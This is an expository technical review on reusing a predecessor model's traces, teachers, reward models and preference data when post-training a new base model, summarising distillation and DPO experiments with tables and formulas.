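In *Surgical Post-Training*, Lin and Han (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on mathematics solutions written by Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Although they kept only solutions with the right final answer, the student's average on six mathematics tests fell from 46.8 to 41.0, and its score on graduate-level science fell by almost ten points.

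Lin and Han then tried to keep Gemini's knowledge while staying close to Qwen's own writing. They had Qwen3-8B attempt each problem and had Gemini correct only the wrong steps in the failed attempts. They discarded any correction in which more than 60% of the text was new.

| Training text for Qwen3-8B | Mathematics (mean of six tests) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
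| None | 46.8 | 48.9 | 83.0 |
| Gemini's own solutions | 41.0 | 39.0 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-8B's own correct solutions | 47.3 | 49.1 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3-8B's attempts, corrected by Gemini | 50.5 | 47.3 | 80.0 |
| The same corrections, with a different loss | 52.1 | 46.8 | 84.8 |

Correcting the student's own attempts turned a loss of 5.8 points in mathematics into a gain of 3.7. Instruction-following still got worse, however, until Lin and Han replaced the SFT loss. Their version, called SPoT, trains on the failed attempt as well as the correction, and it tracks how far the model has moved from its starting point:

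r = β × log [p_now(answer) / p_start(answer)]

In the simplest form of the loss, the update from a correct answer has a weight of 1 − σ(r), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weight starts at one half and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes more probable. Training therefore almost stops on answers the model has already learned, while ordinary SFT keeps training on them.

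The new loss could not make up for unsuitable text. With 2,000 of Gemini's own solutions, the mathematics average was 44.1, compared with 49.0 for 2,000 corrected attempts. Corrected attempts are poor candidates for storage because they fix the mistakes of one particular model. A developer who changes base model would keep the problems and the correction procedure, and rerun it on the new model's mistakes. This need not take much compute. Training on 4,000 corrected pairs took 16 minutes on eight H800 GPUs, although that figure excludes Gemini's work.

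In TESSY, by Huang and colleagues, the teacher and the student take turns writing each reasoning trace. The student starts by writing up to 20 tokens. A small classifier finds where the connecting phrases end and the problem-solving begins, and the program discards everything after that point. The teacher continues from there, and the program cuts its text where the problem-solving ends and the connecting phrases resume. The two alternate until the reasoning is complete, and then the student writes the final answer. The teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote about 78% of the tokens, but the student, Qwen3-8B, wrote most of the connecting phrases.

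They built 80,000 training examples from programming-contest questions and compared several ways of writing the answers.

| Training text for Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 25.4 | 18.8 |
| Written by GPT-OSS-120B | 41.3 | 22.1 | 8.7 |
| Half from each model | 45.5 | 22.0 | 11.9 |
| Student's best of five attempts | 54.6 | 26.1 | 18.3 |
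| Written jointly (TESSY) | 62.9 | 36.7 | 25.4 |

The student lost more than half its score on OJBench, a set of competition problems, after training on the teacher's traces. Mixing whole traces from both models barely helped. Training on the student's own best attempts did almost no harm, but the student didn't learn much from them.

The damage depends on how much the text differs from what the student would write. With a teacher from the student's own family, Qwen3-235B, jointly written traces beat the teacher's unaided traces by only 1.07 points. The difference was 3.45 points with DeepSeek-R1 and nearly 17 with GPT-OSS-120B. A developer who reuses traces from its own previous model is probably closer to the first case. The damage also depends on the student. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger mixture-of-experts model, improved by a point or two when trained on GPT-OSS-120B's unaided traces.

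### Old traces on a raw base

Both experiments began with a finished model, which had a lot of post-training to lose, whereas a successor base model has none yet. When Huang and colleagues trained the raw Qwen3-8B base on the same programming traces, both the teacher's text and the joint text improved it.

Neither the teacher's traces nor the joint ones brought the raw base close to the finished Qwen3-8B on OJBench. The reported differences imply scores of about 7.3 and 7.8 respectively, against 18.8 for the finished model. The researchers conclude that it is better to build on a post-trained model than to start again from the base. A developer with a new base has no post-trained version to build on until someone makes one, so the finding mainly supports doing broad post-training before training on narrow sets of traces, provided that the narrow traces suit the model by then.

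After nine passes over GPT-OSS-120B's traces, the finished Qwen model scored 8.7, little better than a raw base model trained on the same text. On this test, at least, fine-tuning seems to have erased most of the advantage from Qwen's original post-training.

Old traces therefore fit more naturally into mid-training, before the model has a finished style to protect. Olmo 3's developers added reasoning traces at that stage, and K2-Horizon's added records of agents at work. Attempts saved from an earlier model's reinforcement learning can enter in the same way:

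1. During reinforcement learning, the training program saves each attempt with its grade.
2. The developer keeps the successful attempts and removes duplicates, broken output and attempts that exploited a fault in the grader.
3. A script converts tool calls and other markup to the successor's format.
4. The developer mixes the attempts into the successor's mid-training text, then runs new reinforcement learning after it.

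Training on a predecessor's recorded successes could help most with tasks the successor would otherwise always fail, because it may raise the pass rate just enough for reinforcement learning to start working. The reinforcement learning is on-policy, so it can also replace old habits that no longer suit the model, but some unwanted habits from the reused text may remain.

The second step needs more care than it may seem to. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, collected 256 attempts each from a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist, and kept 175 and 92 respectively. A few of the mathematics attempts had fallen into a loop and repeated themselves up to the length limit, so they contained a large share of the tokens. Because the SFT loss is computed per token, a small fraction of looping attempts could dominate what the successor learns.

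### Keeping the questions and rewriting the answers

A developer can avoid much of the mismatch by keeping the old prompts and having the new model answer them. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested how recent those answers have to be. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time and measured the average change on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests. For ordinary SFT they used answers from the larger Llama 3.3 70B, while for reinforcement learning the model in training wrote its own.

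| Model and target task | SFT: gain on target | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain on target | RL: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
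| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A negative loss is a slight improvement. SFT learned instruction-following better than reinforcement learning did, but it damaged other skills far more.

SFT on answers that the student wrote before training began still caused severe forgetting, because the model changed during training while the answers stayed the same. Rewriting the answers at the start of each pass through the data was enough to make the forgetting mild or remove it, and the models still matched ordinary SFT on the target task. SFT on attempts saved during a reinforcement learning run also reduced forgetting. This is mildly encouraging for reusing a predecessor's attempts, although the attempts here came from the same model's training run.

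Regenerating answers takes compute and only works if the model can sometimes get them right. Lin and Han point out that a model with a 1% pass rate needs about 100 attempts on average to produce one correct answer. Old traces are therefore most useful on problems that the successor can't yet solve, and a developer can discard the rest with little loss.

The two teams disagree about why forgetting happens. Chen, Razin and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps reinforcement learning near its starting model and saw little change in forgetting, except in Llama models trained on instructions. They credit on-policy data, which is text the model generates itself. Lin and Han found that a term tying the model to its starting point was decisive. Both results can be true because the experiments removed different things. Reinforcement learning already trains on the model's own text and may not need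 the penalty, while SFT on fixed text has nothing else to keep the model near its starting point.

### Choosing who writes the traces

When a developer does buy or generate new traces, the best available model is not always the best teacher. OpenThoughts, an open project on training data for reasoning models, found that a stronger model was not the better teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes a similar pattern in pretraining experiments. With the student's size and training budget fixed, better teachers helped at first, but beyond some point they made the student worse. Training the student for longer moved that point.

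A developer changing base models has the opposite problem, because the traces come from a model weaker than the one that will learn from them. Direct tests of this are hard to find. The closest is a cross-over experiment by Huang and colleagues. GPT-OSS-120B wrote one set of traces jointly with Qwen3-8B and another with the stronger Qwen3-30B-A3B, and each Qwen model then trained on the set written with the other.

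On OJBench, the stronger student gained 10.1 points from traces it had helped to write and 2.8 points less from traces written with the weaker model, a retention of about 0.72. The weaker student gained 6.7 points from its own joint traces and 1.9 points less from the stronger model's, a retention of 0.71. The nearly identical ratios suggest that the mismatch between writer and student caused the smaller gains and that the writer's ability mattered little. But GPT-OSS-120B supplied most of the reasoning in both sets, so the experiment tests the effect of old phrasing more than that of old solutions. If a weak model had written the whole trace, the successor might also have learned that model's roundabout methods.

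### On-policy distillation

An old model can also teach without supplying the text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher scores each token. One round works as follows:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads that answer and computes, at every position, the probability it would have given to each possible next token. It writes nothing, so this takes a single pass.
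3. The training program measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position.
4. It adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference, and the updated student answers the next prompt.

The usual measure is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With s for the student's probabilities and q for the teacher's, the quantity to minimise is

J = average over the student's own answers of Σₜ Σₐ s(a | context at t) × log [s(a | context at t) / q(a | context at t)]

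The inner sum runs over possible next tokens a, and the outer sum runs over positions in the answer. Suppose the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.6 × log 3 + 0.3 × log(3/7) + 0, or about 0.41. It would be zero if the two sets of probabilities matched.

Many implementations score only the token that the student wrote, using log(q/s). The first token would get a score of log(0.2/0.6), or −1.10, and training would make it less likely. The second would get +0.85. Song and Zheng note that lowering one token's probability doesn't show the student what to write instead, and does very little directly to raise a good alternative that the student considers extremely unlikely. Comparing the full lists of probabilities avoids this problem but means handling more data.

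The method's main advantage is that the teacher gives feedback on the student's own mistakes. Stored traces show how to continue from a good beginning, so they don't guide a student that has already made a mistake. Song and Zheng cite an older imitation-learning result that if a learner copies an expert with a small error rate ε per step, its total error over T steps can grow as fast as εT². This is a serious concern for reasoning traces thousands of tokens long. But the teacher must also be reliable after the student makes a mistake, and even a capable teacher can mislead the student there.

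Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training*, compared sources of training text on questions about financial reports, using Qwen3-1.7B.

| Source of the training signal | Financial questions | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 57.8 |
| Reference answers | 62.3 | 49.1 |
| Answers written by the teacher | 58.7 | 52.1 |
| Student's answers, scored by the teacher | 59.5 | 55.2 |

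Training on the stored reference answers gave the best financial score. On-policy distillation scored almost as well and lost 2.6 points on the general tests, compared with 8.7 for the reference answers. Its advantage over good demonstrations was therefore mostly that the model kept more of its general ability.

Saved student answers don't have the same effect for long. A developer could have a new teacher score a predecessor's attempts, but as Song and Zheng explain, this only updates the scores. The successor would still learn from situations it might never get into itself.

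### Merging specialists into one model

Developers now often train a separate specialist model for each field and then combine them. On-policy distillation does this by using the specialists as teachers for a single student. Each prompt goes to the teacher for its field, such as mathematics or programming, and the student's training objective is the weighted sum of the separate distillation objectives.

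*IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a 654-million-parameter model that the robotics team at the Chinese carmaker Xpeng built to run on small devices. The team fine-tuned a general model, trained five kinds of specialist from it, and distilled them back into the general model. The table also shows the result of merging the specialists' weights with a method called TIES. The last column gives the share of each specialist's improvement that the distilled model achieved.

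| Test | General model | Specialist | Merged weights | Distilled | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 45.8 | 77.5 | 38.5 | 75.6 | 0.94 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 31.2 | 41.5 | 28.7 | 42.1 | 1.06 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 61.0 | 83.9 | 68.9 | 78.6 | 0.77 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 70.1 | 13.4 | 46.3 | 0.26 |

Distillation beat the merged weights on all 13 reported tests, but much of the programming skill was lost. The student was also trained with rewards from programs that checked its answers, so not all of the improvement came from the teachers.

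Merging weights can work better than this. K2-Horizon's developers merged five specialists that way, and Yang, Fan and colleagues have a more careful method that needs no training. For each layer, it finds the weights that best reproduce every specialist's output on the inputs which that specialist meets while reading its own answers:

W = W_base + (Σ Δ_d G_d) (Σ G_d)⁻¹

Here Δ_d is specialist d's diff for the layer, and G_d is the average of xxᵀ over the layer's inputs x. Each specialist's update therefore gets the most weight on the kinds of input that specialist sees. On Olmo 3 7B, the combined model averaged 61.1 over seven mathematics and programming tests, compared with 59.8 for the mathematics specialist and 53.6 for the programming specialist.

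The weight formula works only if all the specialists come from the same base model, so a developer can't use it to combine last year's programming specialist with this year's mathematics specialist. Distillation requires only the teachers' probabilities, so an old specialist could teach any later model that uses the same tokens.

Yang, Jiao and colleagues reused their specialists for a second model, IronLLM-0.6B-Light, which has simpler components that run faster on a chip. Instead of training new specialists, they distilled the first model's specialists directly into the Light model. It scored 73.6 on GSM8K and 69.5 on IFEval, both slightly below the first model, and 31.7 on HumanEval, well below it. Calculating a retention figure would also require the Light model's scores before distillation and after distillation from its own specialists.

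The team gives three reasons for the choice. The first model's specialists were stronger than any the Light model could have produced, the two models had the same pretraining and general fine-tuning stages and so wrote similarly, and reuse saved time. When the student is a successor, only the time saving is certain, because the new model is supposed to be stronger than the old one and its pretraining usually differs.

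### When the student is stronger than the teacher

The distillation objective reaches its minimum when the student matches the teacher exactly, so training on it makes the successor worse at anything it already does better than the teacher. For example, suppose the successor gives the correct next token a probability of 0.80 and the teacher, an old specialist, gives it 0.50. The token's score is log(0.50/0.80), or −0.47, so training lowers the probability of the correct token.

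Old teachers can still be useful despite this, because a new base model is rarely better at everything before post-training. For example, it may be better at mathematics than last year's specialist but not yet trained to use tools. A developer can use the old specialist only on prompts where its pass rate is higher than the student's, and stop when the student catches up. Adding rewards for correct answers, as the IronLLM team did, encourages improvement beyond the teacher's level. Reinforcement learning can then start from the improved student.

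A developer might also avoid the ceiling by training the new model to match the probabilities produced by the output shift. The new model would then learn the old model's improvement from post-training, not its overall level of ability, and the extra models would run only during training.

A different tokenizer is a harder obstacle. Lin and Han point out that on-policy distillation needs identical tokenizers and access to the teacher's probabilities. A developer has full access to its own old models, but the tokenizer may have changed, as it did between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. The teacher then has to teach through text, by writing traces or correcting the student's. TESSY also works across vocabularies by dropping the last word of a passage when the two models would split that word into different tokens.

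Teachers seem to work better when they share the student's base model, though the evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues argue that a teacher is less effective, however good its answers are, if the student gives almost no probability to the teacher's most likely tokens. They therefore made each teacher by training a copy of the student's own base, with a penalty for moving far from it. Their student scored 59.5 on the financial questions and 55.2 on general tests, against 55.5 and 53.0 with an external teacher. But the external teacher provided fixed text while theirs scored the student's own answers, so the comparison changes both the teacher and the training method.

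Experiments with actual upgrades show that an old model can teach a new one. *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training* (2023) used an adapted old model as the teacher for its upgraded successor, in experiments with RoBERTa, a small, earlier-generation language model. It used the teacher's outputs to train a projection that translated the old weight change for the new base. Heirloom did the same for newer phone-sized models, though retraining on the person's real tags worked slightly better. If the original labels still exist, a developer may therefore do better to train on them than on an old model's predictions. If not, relabelling with the teacher's full probabilities is safer than keeping only its top choice, as *UpgradeBench* does.

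### Skills outside the training prompts

A student can match its teacher on the training prompts and still miss part of what the teacher learned. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, first showed this with a very small model and artificial arithmetic problems. The base model had learned problems with 2 to 10 operations, and reinforcement learning taught a copy of it to solve problems with 11 to 14. A student distilled from that copy got 93% to 96% of the teacher's improvement on problems with 11 to 14 operations. It got only 76% to 86% of the improvement on problems with 15 to 17 operations, which neither student nor teacher had trained on.

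With Qwen3-8B the loss was larger. The team trained mathematics specialists by reinforcement learning and distilled each one into a fresh copy of the base model. The students reached 97% of their teachers' scores on easier tests close to the training data, but on harder competition problems they scored 8.6 points below the model they had started from. Their teachers had fallen 11.4 points on those problems, so distillation transferred most of the loss along with the skill.

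A better teacher reduced the problem but did not remove it. Qwen3-32B is stronger than Qwen3-8B on the hard problems too, and students trained on its scores reached 99% of its level on the easier tests, but they still finished 3.0 points below their own starting scores on the hard ones. The narrow choice of prompts was probably the cause. When Wang and colleagues replaced a tenth of the school-level problems with broader mathematics, the student beat its starting model on all five tests. It also equalled the teacher on two sets of competition problems when a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts was right.

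This matters when distilling an old specialist with its original training prompts, which may cover only a small part of what the specialist can do and a far smaller part of what the successor can do. One precaution is to add prompts from other fields and use the student's starting model as the teacher for them. In one test, adding programming prompts this way raised one competition score by 6.7 points and lowered the score on the school problems by 0.2 points.

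Combining skills was harder. Students that learned programming and tool use from a teacher solved 8.1% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, compared with 6.6% before distillation and 9.8% for the teacher. Learning to program and to read long documents did not improve the score on questions about long programs, which stayed at 44, while the two teachers scored 50 and 58. Most of these experiments used a student with 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues also ran a smaller trial on harder problems with Qwen3-235B-A22B, and the weakness remained substantial at that size.

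## Reusing human preference data and reward models

A preference pair stores a prompt, two answers and a judgement of which answer is better. When the base model changes, some of these parts stay useful longer than others. A good prompt may stay useful for years, and so may the judgement that a short, accurate reply is better than a long, vague one. But the two answers came from particular models, and the next model may write nothing like either of them.

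### How a pair trains a model

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns scores into probabilities much as chess ratings do. The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is then

P(1 beats 2) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ is again the sigmoid function. With scores of 3 and 1, the probability is σ(2), or 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce

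loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.13 if the person chose the answer that scored 3, and 2.13 if they chose the other one. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change either loss, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. Reinforcement learning against a reward model usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model. The best possible model under that objective satisfies

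r(x, y) = β log [p(y | x) / p_start(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x

The last term cancels when two answers share a prompt. Substituting the rest into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

loss = −log σ(β log [p(chosen) / p_start(chosen)] − β log [p(rejected) / p_start(rejected)])

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the chosen answer about 150 times more likely and the rejected one about 150 times less likely. One logarithm rises by about 5 and the other falls by about 5, so the value inside the sigmoid is 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the loss falls to 0.31.

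DPO directly changes the probabilities of the two responses in each stored preference pair. If the successor would almost never write either response, much of the training concerns answers its users will rarely see. With a reward model, the successor writes its own answers during training, and the old responses affect it only through what the reward model learned from them.

### Why old comparisons lose accuracy

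If an old model often made arithmetic slips and annotators preferred the answers without them, a reward model trained on those pairs would learn to detect slips. If the successor rarely makes slips and its answers differ in clarity or depth instead, the old judgements are still correct but are little help in ranking the new answers.

As early as 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* described collecting human labels throughout reinforcement learning and retraining the reward model 19 times. Fresh labels were important for summarisation but not for simpler style tasks, so data on some narrow preferences may stay useful longer than data on broad ones.

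*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta routinely collected new preference data. Annotators wrote a prompt, compared answers from two variants of the model, and delivered their judgements in weekly batches. Meta gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons in all. It collected new ones on the latest model before each round of training, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on kinds of answers it hasn't seen. Meta also kept older public datasets with answers from other models, having seen no harm from them.

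A better model may also produce answers that are harder to compare. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs in which they had marked one answer as significantly better, but on only 54.7% of near-ties. If most of a successor's answers are good, more of its pairs will probably be near-ties.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Meta trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, gives the clearest measurement of ageing. Meta collected preferences in batches during late 2024 and, after each batch, trained a new reward model on all the data so far. The table shows how often each reward model picked the answer that annotators had preferred.

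| Newest data in the reward model | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Relative to the 50% that guessing would score, the September reward model's retention on the October batch was 7.2/22.1, or about 0.33. On a separate set of live conversations, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to between 50% and 51.3% on later batches, which is hardly better than guessing. Every reward model started from Llama 3.1 70B, so accuracy fell without any change of base model. But the product and its users' conversations were changing along with the models, and the table doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

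The bottom row is more encouraging for reuse. The December reward model did as well on the September batch as the September model did, so the new judgements didn't contradict the old. Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly constant. Old preference pairs can therefore stay in the training mix, as long as it also includes new ones.

Prompts can also become outdated. The same team ran reinforcement learning twice from one checkpoint, once with prompts from conversations with the latest model and once with prompts from conversations with earlier versions. Training on the recent prompts produced 10.6% more engagement among active users than training on the older ones, and 1.6% more on the measure of how many people engaged. The prompts were unfinished conversations, so they contained the old model's replies. A single question written by a person contains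 no such replies and should stay useful longer.

Theory also gives a reason to expect reward models to become outdated. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) points out that a score for one answer is an implicit comparison with the other answers in the training data. Even with unlimited data, the best-fitting scores therefore depend on which model wrote those answers. A preference model compares two answers directly, so in theory its predictions hardly depend on the source of the data. With limited data, it could still misjudge kinds of answer that were missing from its training set.

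### When the reward model has a different parent

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that using an old reward model unchanged to train a successor can fail even when the mismatch looks small. The team used each of 17 reward models separately to train the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B. That version averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, while the version that Tülu's developers trained with DPO averages 60.3. Reward models that suited the setup raised the average to about the DPO version's level, whether they scored 50 or 68 on the team's own benchmark for reward models.

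Results dropped sharply when the reward models were trained from Llama 3.1 Instruct, even though some had top benchmark scores. Tülu and Llama Instruct share a pretrained base and differ only in post-training. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on a different set of prompts from the one used in reinforcement learning. Changing the strength of the penalty didn't remove the gap. All 17 reward models used Tülu's tokenizer, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement, so the experiment doesn't cover redesigned models with new vocabularies. Malik and colleagues advise developers to reuse a good reward model's training recipe rather than its checkpoint.

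A developer that has kept its preference pairs can train a new reward model fairly cheaply, since it doesn't have to pay annotators again. Meta started Llama 2's reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that both would have the same knowledge. A reward model that lacks some of the chat model's knowledge may penalise true statements or reward invented ones.

An old reward model can still be used to choose among answers a model has already written. Malik and colleagues also had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers from Tülu. Benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87, and sharing a parent model with Tülu mattered much less than in reinforcement learning. This is probably because picking the best answer only selects from text the model already writes, while reinforcement learning keeps moving the model towards whatever scores highly, including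 answers the reward model mistakenly rates highly.

*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) found a similar contrast using a reward model built on Qwen3-8B to label answers from EuroLLM-9B, an unrelated European model. When the reward model labelled a fixed set of answers before training, DPO improved EuroLLM-9B's Danish scores by about 0.6 points. When it instead scored new answers throughout training, the Danish scores stayed within 0.2 points of where they had started. The comparison covered only one language, and the runs that scored new answers used fewer answers per prompt, so it only hints that old reward models are safer for labelling a fixed set of answers than for scoring new ones during training.

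Meta's chat team ran into this problem in a deployed product. A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Engagement among active users then fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide disagreement between the two reward models, as a warning. A developer changing base models would get the same kind of check by running the old and new reward models side by side.

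### Pairs written by another model

Training directly on old pairs could also do harm, because the answers are off-policy, like the borrowed demonstrations that damaged Qwen3-8B. In Zhang and colleagues' main method, EuroLLM-9B writes 64 answers to each prompt and the reward model scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, and an answer about two standard deviations below the average becomes the rejected one. To test off-policy training, they repeated the procedure with answers from aya-3B, a smaller model, and trained EuroLLM-9B on the resulting pairs.

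The largest gain in any language was 3.6 points with EuroLLM's own (on-policy) pairs and 1.7 with aya's. That comparison overstates the advantage of on-policy pairs, because the 3.6 comes from Italian alone, and joint training on all seven languages lowered the Italian score by 1.3. Averaged over the languages in joint training, the gain was about 0.4 points with EuroLLM's own pairs and 0.2 with aya's. This difference fits the idea that preference data ages, but both gains are small. Aya's answers also came from a weaker model, as a predecessor's would, so the test can't show whether they helped less because they were unfamiliar or because they were poor.

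*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied the opposite case, in which the borrowed answers come from a much stronger model. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2, after correcting for length.

| Model in training | Before DPO | Own pairs | Pairs from Qwen2.5-72B | Own answers with a borrowed opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
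| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.6 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 50.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 47.9 | 68.4 | 65.8 | 71.9 |

The borrowed pairs had a retention of 0.95 for Llama and 0.87 for Gemma, counting each model's own pairs as the fresh version. This is far better than the retention for borrowed demonstrations. The source still matters, because pairs from another strong model, Athene-70B, brought Gemma only to 57.2, a retention of 0.45.

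For a lightly trained Mistral model, Qwen's preference pairs worked clearly better than the model's own. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of Qwen's answers, which the Mistral model could not match, and to the model having few established behaviors that unfamiliar text could disrupt.

Their method, in the last column, combines the two sources. Qwen writes the first few tokens, usually two to eight, and the model in training finishes the answer. To measure how natural a text is for the model, they use

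w = exp[average over tokens of log (p(token) / Σᵥ p(v)²)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens v and equals the average probability of a token sampled from the model. A text that is about as probable under the model as the model's own writing therefore has a w of about 1. Under Gemma, w was 0.91 for Gemma's own answers and 0.54 for Qwen's. It was 0.90 for answers with a borrowed opening, which the reward model rated almost as highly as Qwen's.

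### Early and late in training

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds each. Each round used either stored answers from a mixture of models or fresh answers from the model being trained, and the same preference model labelled both. The scores are again length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

| Pairs used in each round | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
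|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Stored | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Stored, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then stored | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama 3, which had already been through extensive post-training, did better with its own answers than with stored pairs in both rounds. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, gained more than twice as much from stored pairs as from its own answers in the first round, but gained most from its own answers in the second. Phi-2, the weakest of the three, did slightly worse after a first round on its own answers. Stored pairs still helped Llama 3 and Zephyr in the second round, but less than in the first. They helped least when the first round had also used them, adding 0.1 points for Llama 3 and 3.0 for Zephyr.

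Sun and colleagues think variety matters early in training and quality matters later. In its first round, Zephyr gained 12.7 points from the mixed answers but only 5.4 from Llama 3's answers, which were better but less varied. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation in *InCo-DPO*, since Zephyr and the lightly trained Mistral are closely related. However, the teams used different reward models. Qwen2.5-72B is also much stronger than Llama 3 8B, so better answers may help a model early in training once the gap in quality is large enough.

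They also offer a simple test for deciding when to switch. The preference model compares the new model's answers with the stored ones for the same prompts. If it rates the stored answers higher more than half the time, the developer trains on the stored pairs. Otherwise, the developer trains on new ones. The test picked the better source in most cases. It was most clearly wrong for Zephyr after a first round of training on the model's own answers, when stored pairs still worked better.

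A successor that has just finished supervised fine-tuning may therefore be able to use old preference pairs for its first preference round, as Zephyr did. If fine-tuning has already made it better than its predecessor, its situation is closer to Llama 3's, and the first round should use pairs of its own answers.

### Pairs built on a quality gap

Ettinger and colleagues, who developed Olmo 3, made preference pairs without human judgement of the answers. Further supervised training on traces from Qwen3-32B had made their reasoning model worse. When they paired each of those traces with a much poorer one and trained with DPO, the model improved because it could still learn from the contrast between the two.

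*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) argues that the difference in quality between two answers matters more than how good either one is. The preference label can simply favor the answer from the larger model. For answers from Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, this rule agreed with GPT-4o's choice 80.5% of the time. Training on the size-based labels and training on GPT-4o's labels gave comparable results on most tests. A possible explanation is that DPO makes one answer more likely and the other less likely, so the effects of habits that both answers share largely cancel out.

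If so, these pairs should transfer to a new base model better than most, and there is some evidence that they do. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using Olmo 3's reasoning pairs, each with one trace from Qwen3-32B and one from Qwen3-0.6B, to train another developer's mixture-of-experts model with DPO. At first, DPO lowered the model's accuracy, although the same recipe had worked on an ordinary dense model. The developers then switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among the experts, which they had tuned for the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. With this change to the training settings, DPO on the same data improved the answers and preserved the model's reasoning.

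*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained two unrelated models on a preference set designed for OLMo 2 1B. On average over seven tests, Qwen2-1.5B gained 3.18 points and Gemma 2 2B gained 3.83. Qwen2-1.5B gained only 0.15 to 1.32 points from pairs written by a single large model and a single small one. Pairs seem to transfer better when a varied set of models writes the responses, as with Zephyr's first round, although these results all come from small models.

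### Writing down the reasons

A stored pairwise label doesn't record why one answer won, because, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, it collapses every criterion into one comparison. A rubric scores each criterion separately. For a question about a medicine, it might give a weight of 0.5 to stating the correct dose, 0.3 to mentioning a dangerous interaction and 0.2 to using plain language. A judge, usually a language model, checks each item, and the answer's score is the sum of the weights for the items it meets. An answer that meets only the first two would score 0.8.

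*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the advantage of a rubric as separating the description of good behaviour from the check on whether an answer shows it. The description does not depend on any model's weights or tokenizer, so the developer can reuse it with the next base model. The developer can also replace the judge that does the checking with a better one and apply the same rubric to answers generated after the rubric was written.

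A developer can also extract rubrics from preference pairs it already owns. In *CDRRM* (2026), a language model lists the differences between the chosen and rejected answers and turns them into criteria. A judge then compares the two answers using only those criteria, and the method discards the rubric if the judge picks the rejected answer. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses a similar check, then groups the remaining criteria into a compact set that can apply to other prompts.

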